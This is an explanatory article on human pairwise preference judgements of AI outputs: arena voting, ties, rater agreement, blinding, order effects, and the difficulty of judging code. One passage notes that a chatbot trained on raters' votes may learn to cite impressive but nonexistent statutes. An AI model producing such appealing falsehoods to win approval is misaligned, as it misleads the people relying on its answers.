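# Human pairwise preference judgements of AI outputs: ties, agreement and the difficulty of judging code

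## What a pairwise preference judgement is

A pairwise preference judgement is a person's answer to the question of which of two outputs for the same prompt is better. Researchers and companies collect these judgements, sometimes by the million, to compare language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) and to train new ones. Some of the people who judge, called raters, are paid, some are experts in a field, and many are members of the public who came to a website to get something done.

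For example, a tenant whose boiler has been out for two weeks might ask a public comparison site for a letter to the landlord. The site shows two letters side by side, marked A and B. Letter A is four sentences long, polite and firm. Letter B fills most of a page and cites a housing statute that supposedly gives the landlord 24 hours to act. The tenant reads both, likes the sound of the statute and clicks the button for B. The site shows the names of the two models only after the tenant has chosen.

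A pairwise preference judgement records one prompt, two replies, the names of the two models and a verdict. The verdict only compares the replies. If the rater preferred B to A, both may still be excellent or both poor, and the choice may have been easy or very close. The record also omits the rater's reason, which may have been the replies' content, length or tone. To learn more, researchers have to ask the rater for more information or collect enough verdicts on the same two models for a pattern to appear.

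Picking the better of two replies needs no shared grading scale. Asking the tenant to grade each letter out of ten would seem to yield more information, but one person's seven is another person's nine. In *Chatbot Arena*, the paper on the best-known comparison site, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain that they decided against grades because it is difficult to hold a large crowd to one standard. Pairwise comparison also suits tasks without an answer key. The chip maker NVIDIA, in the guide to its own comparison tool, advises people to use something else when they have a correct answer and a metric to score against it, since a metric needs no human judge.

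### Paid annotators and arena users

In one common setting, an organisation recruits the raters, supplies the prompts and writes the instructions. The standard example is InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions and described in 2022. OpenAI hired about forty contractors, who ranked between four and nine replies to each prompt from best to worst. Each ranking gives a judgement on every pair of replies (four replies make six pairs, nine make 36), and OpenAI used these pairs to train a second model to predict which reply a contractor would prefer. In tests of the finished product, contractors preferred the replies of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

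Pairwise annotation is still used, though the answers raters can give vary. In NVIDIA's tool, raters see outputs from two randomly selected models with the names hidden. They can express a strong or mild preference, enter a tie, mark both outputs as bad or skip the pair.

The other setting is the arena, a public site where users send their own prompt to two anonymous models and vote on the replies. Chatbot Arena, which researchers from Berkeley and other universities opened in April 2023, made the format popular. Users who can't decide after the first replies can keep chatting with both models until one seems better. Chiang and colleagues gave users four possible answers: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. The last two pick no winner, but "both are bad" also records that both replies failed. A vote that picks a winner is a decisive judgement. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*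 (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that draws made up roughly 30 to 40 percent of votes in each of three arena datasets.

The procedure has changed little since. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026), the same two models answer follow-up prompts until the user votes. The site then reveals their names and draws new models for the next prompt. Users can also pick two models by name and compare them, but only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

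The two settings draw on very different numbers of people. Chiang and colleagues compare their own collection, Chatbot Arena, with one from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Anthropic's contained 338,704 conversations from 143 people, or about 2,400 per person. Chatbot Arena had 243,329 conversations by January 2024 from 90,051 people, or fewer than three per person. An organisation with 143 raters can train them, give the same pair to several of them and notice who judges carelessly. An arena cannot do this with its visitors, and usually only the person who wrote the prompt judges a given pair of replies.

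The tenant does have an advantage over a hired rater, though, because the tenant knows the landlord, knows what has already gone wrong and wants a letter that works. A hired rater comparing the same two letters has to guess at all of this. Arena prompts also come from a wider range of people than a small annotation team could imitate. The early data included more than 100 languages, although 77 percent of the conversations were in English. But even a large crowd of visitors to a free chatbot site may not resemble the people a developer cares about.

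### Chatbot Arena's present name and size

Chatbot Arena has changed its name twice, and the literature uses all three names. It began as a project of LMSYS, a research collective, which gave it a separate website under the address lmarena.ai in September 2024, as LMSys' *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) records. It then became a company called LMArena. In January 2026 the company dropped the first two letters, and since then the platform has been called simply Arena. (With a capital letter the word means this company; in lower case it means any site of the type.)

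On November 22, 2026, the company's leaderboard for text conversations covered 427 models and was based on 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026), nearly forty times as many as in the 2024 paper. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with a score of 1,527, seven points ahead of the next model.

The platform is much bigger than its text leaderboard, because it also runs comparisons of images, videos, websites and search results. In *$100M in eight months*, its chief executive, Angelopoulos, gave totals in mid-2026 of more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly visitors. That is about one vote for every eight or nine conversations, partly because one chat mode has no voting. Where voting is available it is optional, so the voters are a self-selected group of users.

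### What the votes are for

The judgements are used to rank models. The simplest way is by win rate, the share of its comparisons that a model wins, but a win rate means little unless the reader knows how ties were handled. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that estimates each model's strength from all the votes together.

Developers also use votes to train chatbots. The second model in the InstructGPT project was a reward model, a model trained to predict human preference. A reward model can take the raters' place during training. It scores the chatbot's replies, more of them than forty contractors could ever have read, and training pushes the chatbot towards replies with high scores. The chatbot picks up the raters' habits along with their good judgement. If people in the tenant's position regularly vote for the letter with the statute in it, a chatbot trained this way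 will learn to cite statutes, whether or not they are real. Arena also shares some of its users' feedback with model developers to help them improve their models, according to its *How It Works*.

Votes can also matter to decisions about releasing a model, before the public has heard of it. Developers place unreleased models on Arena under codenames, often several variants at once, and Arena tells its users that their votes can influence "which models move forward". Maginative's *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company* reports that OpenAI and other companies have tested models there before a wider release. The Next Web (2026) describes developers and labs consulting the rankings before releases and product decisions. This doesn't mean that votes alone decide what is released, since developers have plenty of other tests to look at.

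A good deal of money now depends on the answers too. Arena sells evaluations to AI labs and other businesses, and Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported in June that this service had reached 100 million dollars in annualised revenue. In October investors valued the company at 3.1 billion dollars, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). So the company that runs the most prominent ranking earns money from some of the firms it ranks. That is a reason to want a procedure that outsiders can check, though it doesn't show that the ranking is wrong.

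### Where the method comes from

Paired comparison is much older than AI writing. In 1927 the American psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone published what he called the law of comparative judgement. He observed that the same thing doesn't make exactly the same impression on people every time. People will nearly always put two things in the same order if they are far apart in, say, loudness or beauty, but the order will often flip if they are close together. The share of people who put one above the other therefore indicates how far apart they are, and a researcher can build a scale from pairwise choices alone. Thurstone applied this method to qualities with no physical measure. In one study, students compared nineteen crimes two at a time and chose the more serious of each pair, without having to give any crime a numerical score.

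Chatbot Arena turns these choices into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Elo rating used in chess, which updates two players' scores after each game, is closely related. Arena reported Elo scores at first, but Chiang and colleagues switched to Bradley–Terry because they considered it better for statistical estimation.

Researchers in machine translation met this difficulty with language. A sentence has many acceptable translations, so comparing a translation with a single reference is of limited use. For years the organisers of the field's main annual competition, the Workshop on Machine Translation, had people rank up to five translations of a sentence, and derived pairwise results from the rankings. In 2017 they switched to having raters score each translation from 0 to 100, and corrected the scores for how strict each rater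 had been. This is a counterexample to the idea that people can't grade on a scale. But the correction requires enough scores from each rater to estimate that person's strictness, which an arena with fewer than three votes per user would not have.

OpenAI researchers collected human comparisons of machine-written summaries in 2020. InstructGPT later extended the practice to the kind of general instructions people now type into chatbots. Tang and colleagues trace the comparison of language models' replies back to InstructGPT, which is slightly too late.

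### Reliability, validity and running the code

Suppose the tenant's statute doesn't exist, and ten more raters read the same two letters and all choose B. Their judgements are perfectly reliable, because independent raters gave the same result, but useless as a measure of which letter is more accurate. They lack validity, which means they don't track the quality they are meant to measure.

Whether votes are valid evidence depends on what somebody wants to measure. The ten votes are good evidence of which letter people like better. The Next Web describes Arena's subject as what people prefer rather than what is factually correct, so it is a mistake to read a high place on the leaderboard as proof that a model's answers are right. HedgeCo.Net reports that Arena now also measures factuality and models' ability to carry out tasks.

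More data improves reliability but doesn't fix a lack of validity. If some raters err towards A and others towards B, a few thousand votes will largely cancel the errors out, which is why an arena can use casual voters. An error that most raters share doesn't cancel, so more votes make the ranking more precise without correcting it. High agreement among raters is therefore evidence of reliability, but it doesn't establish validity. Testing validity requires an outside standard, such as the judgement of an expert who looks up the statute.

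Computer code makes this gap unusually wide. A rater can read a program as text, but the person who asked for it wanted what it does. Reading the source code can lead to a different verdict from execution, which means running the program and observing what happens. *BIGCODEARENA* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a study of an arena that runs the code for its users, gives the example of a prompt for a gallery website that adapts to the size of the screen. Both models wrote code that looked reasonable, and a reader would have had difficulty choosing between them. When the code ran, model B's version produced a working and attractive grid of pictures, while model A's fell short. A small difference in the text of a program can change its behaviour completely, so a rater who only reads the code has to simulate the run mentally, often over hundreds of lines. Many raters lack the training for that,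 and those who have it can still get it wrong.

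## Setting up a blind comparison

Before collecting votes, an organiser has to decide whether a comparison suits the question, whose prompts to use, whom to ask and what to tell them. The next steps are to hide the models' names, place the outputs on the screen and choose which models to pair.

### Comparison or separate scores

The main alternative to comparison is to have raters score one output at a time. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025), Song, Riley and colleagues tried both with professional translators, who judged machine translations of news from Chinese into English and from English into German.

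The translators worked in three set-ups. In the first, they saw a single translation and marked the type and severity of every error, and the researchers calculated a score from the marks. In the second, they marked errors in the same way but saw two translations of the same text side by side. In the third, they saw two translations and only compared them on a five-point scale, from "much better" on one side to "much better" on the other, with "about the same" in the middle. The same three translators judged a given text in all three set-ups. Song and colleagues deliberately paired systems of similar quality, which made the task hard.

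| | One at a time, errors marked | Side by side, errors marked | Side by side, choice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Chinese–English | 0.218 | 0.251 | 0.238 |
| Agreement, English–German | 0.235 | 0.359 | 0.240 |
| Consistency on shared errors, Chinese–English | 26.8% | 67.5% | – |
| Consistency on shared errors, English–German | 45.1% | 78.7% | – |
| Ties, Chinese–English | 7.4% | 16.6% | 18.6% |
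| Ties, English–German | 6.9% | 11.5% | 16.2% |
| Time per output | baseline | about 20% more | about 60% less |

The agreement figures are Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Consistency, which measures how often a translator marked the same words when an error occurred in both translations, improved the most. Translators who saw the texts separately often caught a mistake in one and missed the same mistake in the other, so a system could lose points through bad luck.

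Agreement between translators improved much less. Without error marking, it was barely higher than for separate scoring (0.240 against 0.235 for German), and Song and colleagues acknowledge that working side by side did not significantly raise agreement among their experts. The better argument for a simple choice is that it took less than half the time and put the systems in nearly the same order. All five Chinese–English pairs kept their order, and the one German pair that reversed did so by a statistically insignificant margin.

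Some of the improvement may also be due to practice, because the translators did the separate scoring in 2023 and the side-by-side scoring in 2024. For Chinese–English, consistency rose from 26.8 to 46.9 percent even between translations that nobody had seen together. Song and colleagues suggest that comparing had sharpened the translators' standards, but another year of experience could have had the same effect.

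Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, object to scores on more theoretical grounds. They show that the usual procedure, which ranks models by their average rating on a scale from 1 to 5, can reverse a rater's real preference. Suppose a rater values model X's two outputs at 1.9 and 3.9 and model Y's at 2.1 and 3.1, but has to round each value up to a whole number. X is better on average, by 2.9 to 2.6. After rounding, X gets a 2 and a 4 while Y gets a 3 and a 4, so Y wins by 3.5 to 3. This kind of reversal can only happen when the models' true averages are less than a point apart, but that is common when a new model is a small improvement on an old one.

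A finer scale fixes the rounding, but some raters will still be stricter than others. Averaging also lets good outputs make up for bad ones, but a company might refuse to use a chatbot that occasionally insults customers, however good its other replies are.

To test their argument, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky had 90 crowdworkers read stories by a human and by four sizes of GPT-3. Earlier research led them to expect five results, for example that readers would prefer each larger model to the next smaller one. Average ratings showed two of the five, and the method they propose showed all five. Their method differs from arena voting because each worker read five stories from each system before estimating the percentage chance that one system was the better writer. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also distrust comparisons of single outputs, since a model can win most of them and still be the worse choice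 if it sometimes fails catastrophically. Their experiment therefore gives good reason to distrust averaged ratings, but it doesn't show that arena votes are reliable.

Scores are still better for judging whether an output is good enough. A firm deciding whether to let a chatbot answer customers needs to know how many of its answers are acceptable, and a win over another chatbot doesn't show this. Scores also become more attractive as the number of models grows, because ten models make 45 possible pairs. Song and colleagues could compare only five pairs per language. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky accept scores when raters use a continuous scale anchored by examples of the best and worst possible outputs, and when there is no risk of a single disastrous output. Machine translation comes close to meeting these conditions, but story writing doesn't, because good stories differ too much from one another.

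An organiser can also ask raters to judge whether replies are correct before choosing a winner. *PresenceBench* (2026), a study of how models adapt to a user's state of mind, used this approach, and a second rater checked a fifth of the pairs. On another chance-corrected scale, agreement was 0.959 for correctness, 0.884 for adequacy and 0.551 for the winner. The study had only two raters, but the large gap suggests that a separate judgement of correctness can be more reliable than a preference.

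### Whose prompts

The organiser can write the prompts or let the raters bring their own, as arenas do. Fixed prompts let several people judge the same two outputs and can cover rare situations, but they may be less realistic.

The choice of tasks can change the ranking. For *Copilot Arena* (2025), Chi, Chen and colleagues built a code editor add-on that offers programmers two completions from different models while they work. They collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 users. The resulting ranking of ten models barely correlated with the rankings from three sets of fixed coding problems (0.1 or lower, where 1 would mean the same order). Its correlation with Chatbot Arena's coding ranking was 0.62. When they split their votes by task, 28 of the 90 win rates of one model against another differed substantially between algorithm problems and ordinary work on websites and servers. Only six differed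 substantially between Python and other programming languages. A test made up of competition puzzles may therefore be a poor guide to which model is better for building a website.

Raters' own prompts have gaps too. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) paid 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to talk to two anonymous models about any topic. About 72 percent of the conversations were requests for information. When asked which model was better on trust, ethics and safety, participants declared a tie 65 percent of the time. The researchers suggest that free conversation didn't bring up these qualities often enough for people to compare them. An organiser who cares about how models handle medical emergencies, for example, will have to write prompts about them.

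Petrova and colleagues required conversations of at least three turns and sent every message to both models. Two separate conversations would soon have diverged, and raters would have been comparing the conversations as much as the models. However, a follow-up written with one model's reply in mind may fit the other's badly.

### Which raters

The right raters depend on whether the organiser wants to know what a population likes or what a competent judge would find. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that, to learn about a population, it is better to have many people judge a few outputs each than to have a few diligent people judge most of them. The mix of people matters as well. Petrova and colleagues recruited set numbers of people by age, ethnicity and politics, and found the largest differences between age groups. Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, ranked first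 among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those over 55. In Britain it fell from second to tenth. On average, a model's rank among the 28 models differed by 2.8 places between an age group and the whole sample, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Because a mostly young sample would have produced a noticeably different leaderboard, they weighted the groups according to census figures.

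Experts are worth their higher price when quality is hard to judge, as with a translation from a language the reader doesn't know. But when there are only a few experts, one unusual judge can distort the results. Song and colleagues had eight translators judge Chinese–English translations, and one marked far more errors than the others. They excluded every segment that translator had judged, which left 220 of the 377 segments.

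A blind comparison can combine a crowd with experts. Zhuo and colleagues opened their code arena to the public and also recruited 15 volunteers with programming experience. The volunteers received detailed guidelines. They had to vary their prompts and exchange at least two messages with the models before voting.

### What to ask

Raters who are asked only which output is better must decide what "better" means. Given two versions of a tenant's letter, some would choose the more forceful one, and others would look up the statute. Good instructions specify whose needs to consider and whether to check facts, without hinting at the result the researchers hope for. For example, in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember facts about their users, the instructions asked participants which answer they would prefer to receive. They avoided suggesting that a more personal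 answer was better, because the votes would then have partly measured participants' willingness to follow that suggestion.

Researchers interested in two qualities can ask about each. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 students compared AI answers with answers from a real discussion platform. They chose which answer looked more like the work of a real user and which they would rather like or endorse. The instructions were to judge these separately, but both questions were on the same page, so the response to one may still have influenced the response to the other.

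Asking raters to judge outputs on separate criteria can explain a result that an overall verdict does not. In the study by Petrova and colleagues, Grok 3 ranked second for task performance and reasoning but eighth for communication style. However, raters find it harder to choose between outputs on a single criterion. Only 10 percent of overall verdicts were ties, compared with 65 percent for trust, ethics and safety, so a question about a narrow criterion may need many more raters to get the same number of decisive judgements.

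An organiser who asks only about criteria also has to combine them somehow. Averaging assumes that they all matter equally, which is rarely what people think. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend asking for an overall preference as well, so that the raters do the weighing themselves. Zhuo and colleagues followed this pattern, with one overall vote and optional questions on matters such as correctness, efficiency and ease of maintenance. That seems the best default. (Whether raters may answer "tie" is a separate decision.)

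### Hiding the models' identity

Raters who know that a reply comes from a famous company may judge the company instead of the reply. Hiding the names until after the vote prevents this, and it is sensible to hide other people's votes too. In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) showed human raters pairs of answers along with an invented statistic, such as "85 percent of people believe this system is better". The raters' choices counted as following the invented majority in 47 percent of cases, compared with about 25 percent for random choice. The study tested real model names only on automated judges, whose verdicts changed markedly.

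Removing the name doesn't always make a model anonymous. A reply may mention its maker, in which case the organiser should discard the vote. Style can also give a model away. The main finding of *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text* (2025), stated in its title, is only indirect evidence of this, because telling AI from human writing is easier than telling one model from another. But a person who votes every day, and sees the names after every vote, has plenty of opportunity to learn that one model uses a lot of bullet points and another often opens with a compliment.

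The remedy is to limit how often a rater sees the same models. Petrova and colleagues randomly assigned new pairs to people who returned for another round. The ChatGPT study randomised the order of the articles and didn't tell raters which human and AI articles were paired. Both measures are harder to apply in an arena, where the most active users choose how often to come back.

### Which side, and when

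If model A always appears on the left, judges who tend to choose the left will favour A. Randomising the sides for each comparison gives both models the same expected benefit from this tendency. Automated judges need this randomisation. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), when they had to pick a winner, swapping the two summaries reversed their verdict in 24 to 53 percent of pairs, depending on the judge.

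There is much less evidence about people, and hardly any of it comes from people comparing two chatbot replies in both orders. In the most relevant test, a small one, Koo and colleagues showed crowdworkers each pair in both orders. The workers chose the same position both times, whichever answer was there, in 20 percent of cases. A person flipping a coin would choose the first position both times in 25 percent of cases, so the result is weak evidence for any human order effect.

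*PRISM-X* (2026) presented four replies in random order, so without position bias each position should have received about 25 percent of the top ranks. People gave the four positions 24.1, 23.2, 24.1 and 28.6 percent, a small but statistically significant advantage for the last. Models that stood in for human judges had a much stronger bias, but towards the first position, which received 33.8 percent against 15.0 percent for the last.

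Chi and colleagues found by far the largest human effect. When shown two code completions, their programmers chose the top one 86 percent of the time. The interface may explain much of this, because accepting the top completion took one key (Tab) and accepting the bottom one took two (Shift and Tab). The researchers doubt that people were pressing Tab automatically, since they took a median of six seconds to accept the top completion. But they took nine seconds to accept the bottom one, so choosing it evidently involved more thought.

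Randomisation makes a bias of this size fair to both models, but it doesn't restore the lost information. Suppose some votes go to the top completion regardless of merit, and the rest depend on merit and split evenly between top and bottom. For the top completion to get 86 percent of the votes, 72 percent would have to be automatic. A model that deserved to win 70 percent of its comparisons would then win only about 56 percent. It is better to remove the cause, for example by making both choices equally easy, and to record each output's position so that somebody can check for bias.

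Studies outside AI also give mixed results on the effect of order. In *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands*, people chose the healthier of two described health states and later saw some pairs again. They repeated their choice 74.1 percent of the time when the order was unchanged and 72.7 percent when it was reversed, a difference of little practical importance. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) reports a larger effect on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. In 2009 the sites began to show answers with equal scores in random order instead of oldest first. Before then, older answers were up to 30 percent more likely to be chosen when they came first. In *First Is Best*, people associated the first of two options more strongly with "better" in a test of automatic associations, but showed no such preference when asked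 directly. These results suggest that order has a small effect when people read two outputs carefully, and a larger one when the layout makes it easy to take the first acceptable option. Randomising the order takes almost no effort, so there is little reason to leave it out.

Speed can also reveal which model wrote a reply, and it can influence a vote directly. If one reply appears ten seconds before the other, the rater may have settled on it before seeing the alternative. Chi and colleagues therefore waited until both outputs were complete, as did Zhuo and colleagues, who also waited for both programs to run. Petrova and colleagues let the replies appear word by word, so that participants could notice differences in speed. This is reasonable if the organiser wants to measure speed too, but the votes then no longer measure the quality of the text alone. The drawback of waiting for both outputs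 is that raters always wait for the slower model. The longer the programmers in Chi and colleagues' study had to wait, the less likely they were to accept either completion.

### Checking that raters pay attention

Paid raters can earn money faster by clicking at random, and ordinary preference questions can't expose this because they have no right answer. Organisers can mix in check items, which are pairs with a known answer. For example, if the prompt asks for a letter to a landlord, one response could be the letter and the other a recipe for soup. The correct choice should be obvious to anyone who reads both responses, or raters with unusual taste will fail the check along with careless ones.

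Such checks can remove a sizeable share of the data. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* excluded 151 of 972 judgements, or 16 percent, because of failed attention checks, incomplete pairs or other abnormal behaviour. Petrova and colleagues used an AI model to detect one-word messages and repeated pasting during the conversation and warn the participant. They removed participants after three warnings, which affected less than 1.6 percent of the sample. The two percentages measure different things, so they don't show which method works better. Neither method catches an attentive rater who believes the made-up statute in the tenant example. To catch that error, the organiser needs check items in which the better-sounding output contains a known mistake, and raters who can be expected to find it.

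### Choosing which models meet

With more than two models, something has to decide which pair each rater sees. Drawing all pairs with equal probability is simple, but a model that joins late will have few votes for a long time. Zhuo and colleagues solve this by giving each model a weight. The probability of drawing models i and j is

p(i,j) = (wᵢ × wⱼ) / S,

where wᵢ and wⱼ are the two models' weights and S is the sum of these products over all possible pairs. Established models have equal weights, and a new model temporarily has a higher one.

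Suppose three established models, A, B and C, each have a weight of 1, and a new model, N, has a weight of 2. The pairs AB, AC and BC each have a product of 1, while AN, BN and CN each have a product of 2. The products add up to 9, so in 900 comparisons each pair of old models will appear about 100 times and each pair with N about 200 times. N will take part in about 600 comparisons, compared with 450 if all weights were equal. Doubling its weight raises its number of comparisons by only a third, because with equal weights it would already take part in half of them. In a larger field, the number would come closer to doubling.

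Other organisers choose pairs for different reasons. Petrova and colleagues used an adaptive method based on TrueSkill, a rating system from video games, which favours pairs whose outcome is hard to predict. This makes better use of a limited number of raters, because a match between the best and the worst model would mostly confirm what is already known. Chi and colleagues favoured pairs of fast models, while still giving the others some chance of being chosen, and cut the median wait from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds.

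All of these methods give models different sets of opponents, which makes plain win rates misleading. A strong model that mostly meets other strong models may win only half its comparisons, while a mediocre one does better against weak opponents. An organiser who samples unevenly should publish how the pairs were drawn and use a ranking method that accounts for each opponent's strength.

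## Choosing which answers raters may give

A rater who has read both outputs may have no preference, or may think that neither is any good. The organiser finds this out only if the rater is allowed to say so. Product testers have compared foods and drinks in pairs for decades without settling on one set of answers. The Australian Wine Research Institute's guide to wine tasting, *Paired Preference*, requires every taster to name a winner. ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Paired Preference Test* (2025), an industry standard, allows either a forced choice or a "no preference" option.

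### The formats

The table gives wording that an organiser could use for each of the common formats.

| Format | What the rater reads | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Which reply is better? Please choose one, even if the difference is very small. | A; B |
| One tie option | Which reply is better? Choose "tie" if you have no preference. | A; B; tie |
| Tie plus "both bad" | Which reply is better? Choose "tie" if both are usable and you have no preference. Choose "both bad" if you could use neither. | A; B; tie; both bad |
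| Graded scale with a midpoint | How do the two replies compare? | A much better; A slightly better; about the same; B slightly better; B much better |
| Graded scale without a midpoint | How do the two replies compare? Please choose a side, even if the difference is very small. | A much better; A slightly better; B slightly better; B much better |
| Permission to skip (added to any of the above) | If you can't judge this pair, skip it and tell us why. | I don't know the subject; a reply didn't load; other reason |

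A graded scale without a midpoint still forces a choice, but it lets the organiser separate hesitant answers from confident ones. Its weakness is that one person may choose "much better" where another would choose "slightly better" for the same difference. With a midpoint, the scale also records ties, as it did for Song and colleagues' translators.

A rater who declares a tie has judged that neither output wins, while a rater who skips has made no judgement, but the two are easy to confuse. *Comparison of Consumer Panels in Paired Preference Test. II*, an old study of toothpaste testers, reports that 26.1 percent of people in the national panel and 20.8 percent in the local panel voted for neither toothpaste. When the researchers checked these people's response sheets, they found that the children had given no information, whereas the adults had found no difference between the toothpastes.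 The missing votes alone would not have shown this, so study designers should ask raters who skip to give a reason.

### What a tie can mean

A single tie button merges at least four situations. In one, the outputs are equally good because the prompt was too easy to separate the models, as when somebody asks for the capital of Australia and both models reply "Canberra".

Suppose somebody asks for a vegan cake recipe without nuts, and one model's recipe contains butter while the other's contains ground almonds. Neither is usable, but if raters can only record this as a "tie", the organiser can't distinguish it from the Canberra case. Food researchers have the same problem. *Consumer Perceptions and Acceptability of Traditional Dishes Prepared with Provitamin A-Biofortified Maize* points out that a paired preference test alone doesn't show whether people like a dish, since they may dislike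 both and choose the one they dislike less. The participants in that study therefore also rated the dishes on a scale of five faces.

A "both bad" button solves only part of this problem. The cook may find both recipes unusable and still think the one with butter is easier to fix, but the four-answer format lets the cook report only one of these judgements. The cook could report both if asked separately which recipe is better and whether they would use either as it stands.

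Outputs can also be good in different respects. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues describe a user of an arena for AI search tools who typed only "Potatoes". One reply covered the history and nutritional value of potatoes, and the other covered varieties and cooking methods. The user preferred the cooking reply, but the researchers considered both relevant. Somebody with no particular use in mind could reasonably have called it a tie, though the replies had little in common. Asking raters about each criterion would bring out the difference, and so would a clearer prompt.

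A tie is most misleading when the rater can't tell which answer is better. Suppose one model says it is safe to take two medicines together and the other says it isn't. A rater without medical knowledge might choose "tie" because both replies sound sensible. The vote then treats a correct answer as equal to one that could put somebody in hospital. The same can happen with two programs when only one is secure and the rater can't see the flaw. Such pairs should go to a rater who knows the subject.

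In food tests, too, people choose "no preference" for different reasons. Lam, King and colleagues (2015), in *Investigating preference and discrimination via tetradic preference testing*, gave 100 consumers fruit drinks with 7 or 8 percent sugar, and potato chips with full or reduced salt. Those who chose "no preference" included people who could tell the samples apart and people who couldn't. These results are preliminary, but they suggest that a tie doesn't always mean the rater saw no difference.

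### The case for forced choice

Some people who say they have no preference do have a slight one, and a forced choice can reveal it. In the 1880s the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce and the psychologist Joseph Jastrow tested a similar idea on themselves by judging which of two nearly equal weights pressed harder on a finger. They had to answer every time, and even when they felt they were guessing, they were right more often than chance would explain. They could check their answers because one weight was heavier. Nobody can check a slight preference for one of two AI-written letters this way, and it may be due to the letter's length as easily as to its quality.

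The other argument for forced choice is that it stops raters from clicking "tie" to avoid the work of comparing two long replies. But raters who don't want to read the replies can still choose A or B at random. This is harder to detect than declaring a tie on 90 percent of pairs, because choosing each side about half the time looks normal in the data.

Forced choice records guesses as preferences. Suppose raters compare 1,000 pairs of outputs from models A and B. They have a real preference in 400 pairs, choosing A in 280 and B in 120, and no preference in the other 600. If they can declare ties, A wins 70 percent of the decisive judgements. If they must choose and they split the 600 evenly, A wins 580 of the 1,000, or 58 percent. A still ranks ahead of B, but its lead looks much smaller.

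If the undecided raters lean slightly towards A and choose it in 55 percent of the 600 pairs, A's total rises to 610, and the forced choice has recorded a slight preference that a tie button would have hidden. But undecided raters may instead choose out of a habit unrelated to quality. If they tend to pick the longer reply, and model B writes longer replies, B might get 70 percent of the 600 and win by 540 to 460, even though most raters with a real preference preferred A. Randomising the sides doesn't help, because B's replies are longer on either side of the screen.

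So the argument depends on what people do when they have no preference. Product testers have studied this by giving people two identical samples.

### Preferences between identical things

In *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not* (2003), Jeon, Kim and colleagues gave more than 2,000 consumers pairs of samples believed to be identical. In the experiments with potato chips and a single "no preference" option, only about 30 percent of people chose that option, and the rest said they preferred one of the samples. Moving the option to first, second or third place on the response sheet made no significant difference.

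When the sheet had two or three versions of "no preference", the share of people who chose one of them rose to as much as 60 percent. Adding a "both bad" button beside a tie button may therefore raise the total number of ties even if the outputs are no closer in quality. Comparing tie rates from two sites with different buttons is risky for the same reason.

People's backgrounds also affect how often they choose "no preference". Jeon and colleagues found fewer "no preference" answers among Korean consumers than among Americans. In *Biases in paired preference tests*, Hasegawa, Ishii and colleagues (2019) gave grapefruit juices to 96 Americans and 192 Japanese. When the juices were identical, 24 percent of the Americans but only 9 percent of the Japanese chose "no preference". The researchers found no clear tendency to prefer the first sample, so a simple order effect doesn't explain why people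 stated preferences between identical juices.

One likely explanation is that participants assume there is a difference to find. Another is that two sips of the same juice don't always taste the same, as Thurstone's theory would predict, so some of these preferences may be sincere. Either way, an organiser can't assume that everyone who names a winner would name it again.

Product researchers therefore measure how many people state a preference between identical samples, and call the expected result the identicality norm. *Paired preference data with a no-preference option*, by Christensen, Ennis and colleagues, provides statistical tests that compare answers about two real products with answers about identical ones. If 76 percent of Americans state a preference between identical juices, the same percentage for two different juices means little. A higher percentage, or a lopsided split between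 the two juices, would be evidence of real preferences.

This method can't be copied directly for AI outputs, because raters would notice that two texts were identical. The nearest equivalent is to compare two replies from the same model to the same prompt. One reply may be better, so raters who pick a winner aren't necessarily wrong. But over many prompts neither set of replies should have an advantage, and the share of ties gives a baseline for pairs from two different models.

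Forced choice produces no ties, so the organiser has to detect guessing in some other way. *Measuring Simple Preferences* (1985) warns that people who can't tell two products apart choose by chance, which biases the result. It compares two remedies. Each person either makes four paired comparisons, or makes one and also does two triangle tests, which involve finding the odd one out among three samples.

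The market research magazine Quirk's describes a simpler version, in which people judge the same pair twice and the analyst removes those who contradict themselves. In a database of 119 tests, this revealed 13 significant differences that simpler procedures would have missed. The article also reports that 60 to 80 percent of people often can't tell the products apart. Two rounds don't catch all of them, because someone who guesses at random will give the same answer twice half the time. A rater who sees the same two texts again may also repeat the earlier answer from memory.

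Repeated forced choices can also make people look more decided than they are. *Do Adolescent Hearing Aid Users Prefer Digital Noise Reduction to Be Activated?* counted a participant as having no preference only if they had chosen every setting in exactly half of its trials. One participant met this standard. Someone guessing at random would usually miss it, since the chance of getting exactly four heads in eight coin flips is only 27 percent. The researchers may therefore have counted some guessers as having a preference.

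The percentages from the chip and juice taste tests don't apply to AI outputs, because a rater can reread a text, look up facts and give reasons, none of which helps much in comparing two sips of juice. But some raters of text probably also state preferences they don't have, and probably do so more often when they have fewer ways to decline.

### How often arena users declare a tie

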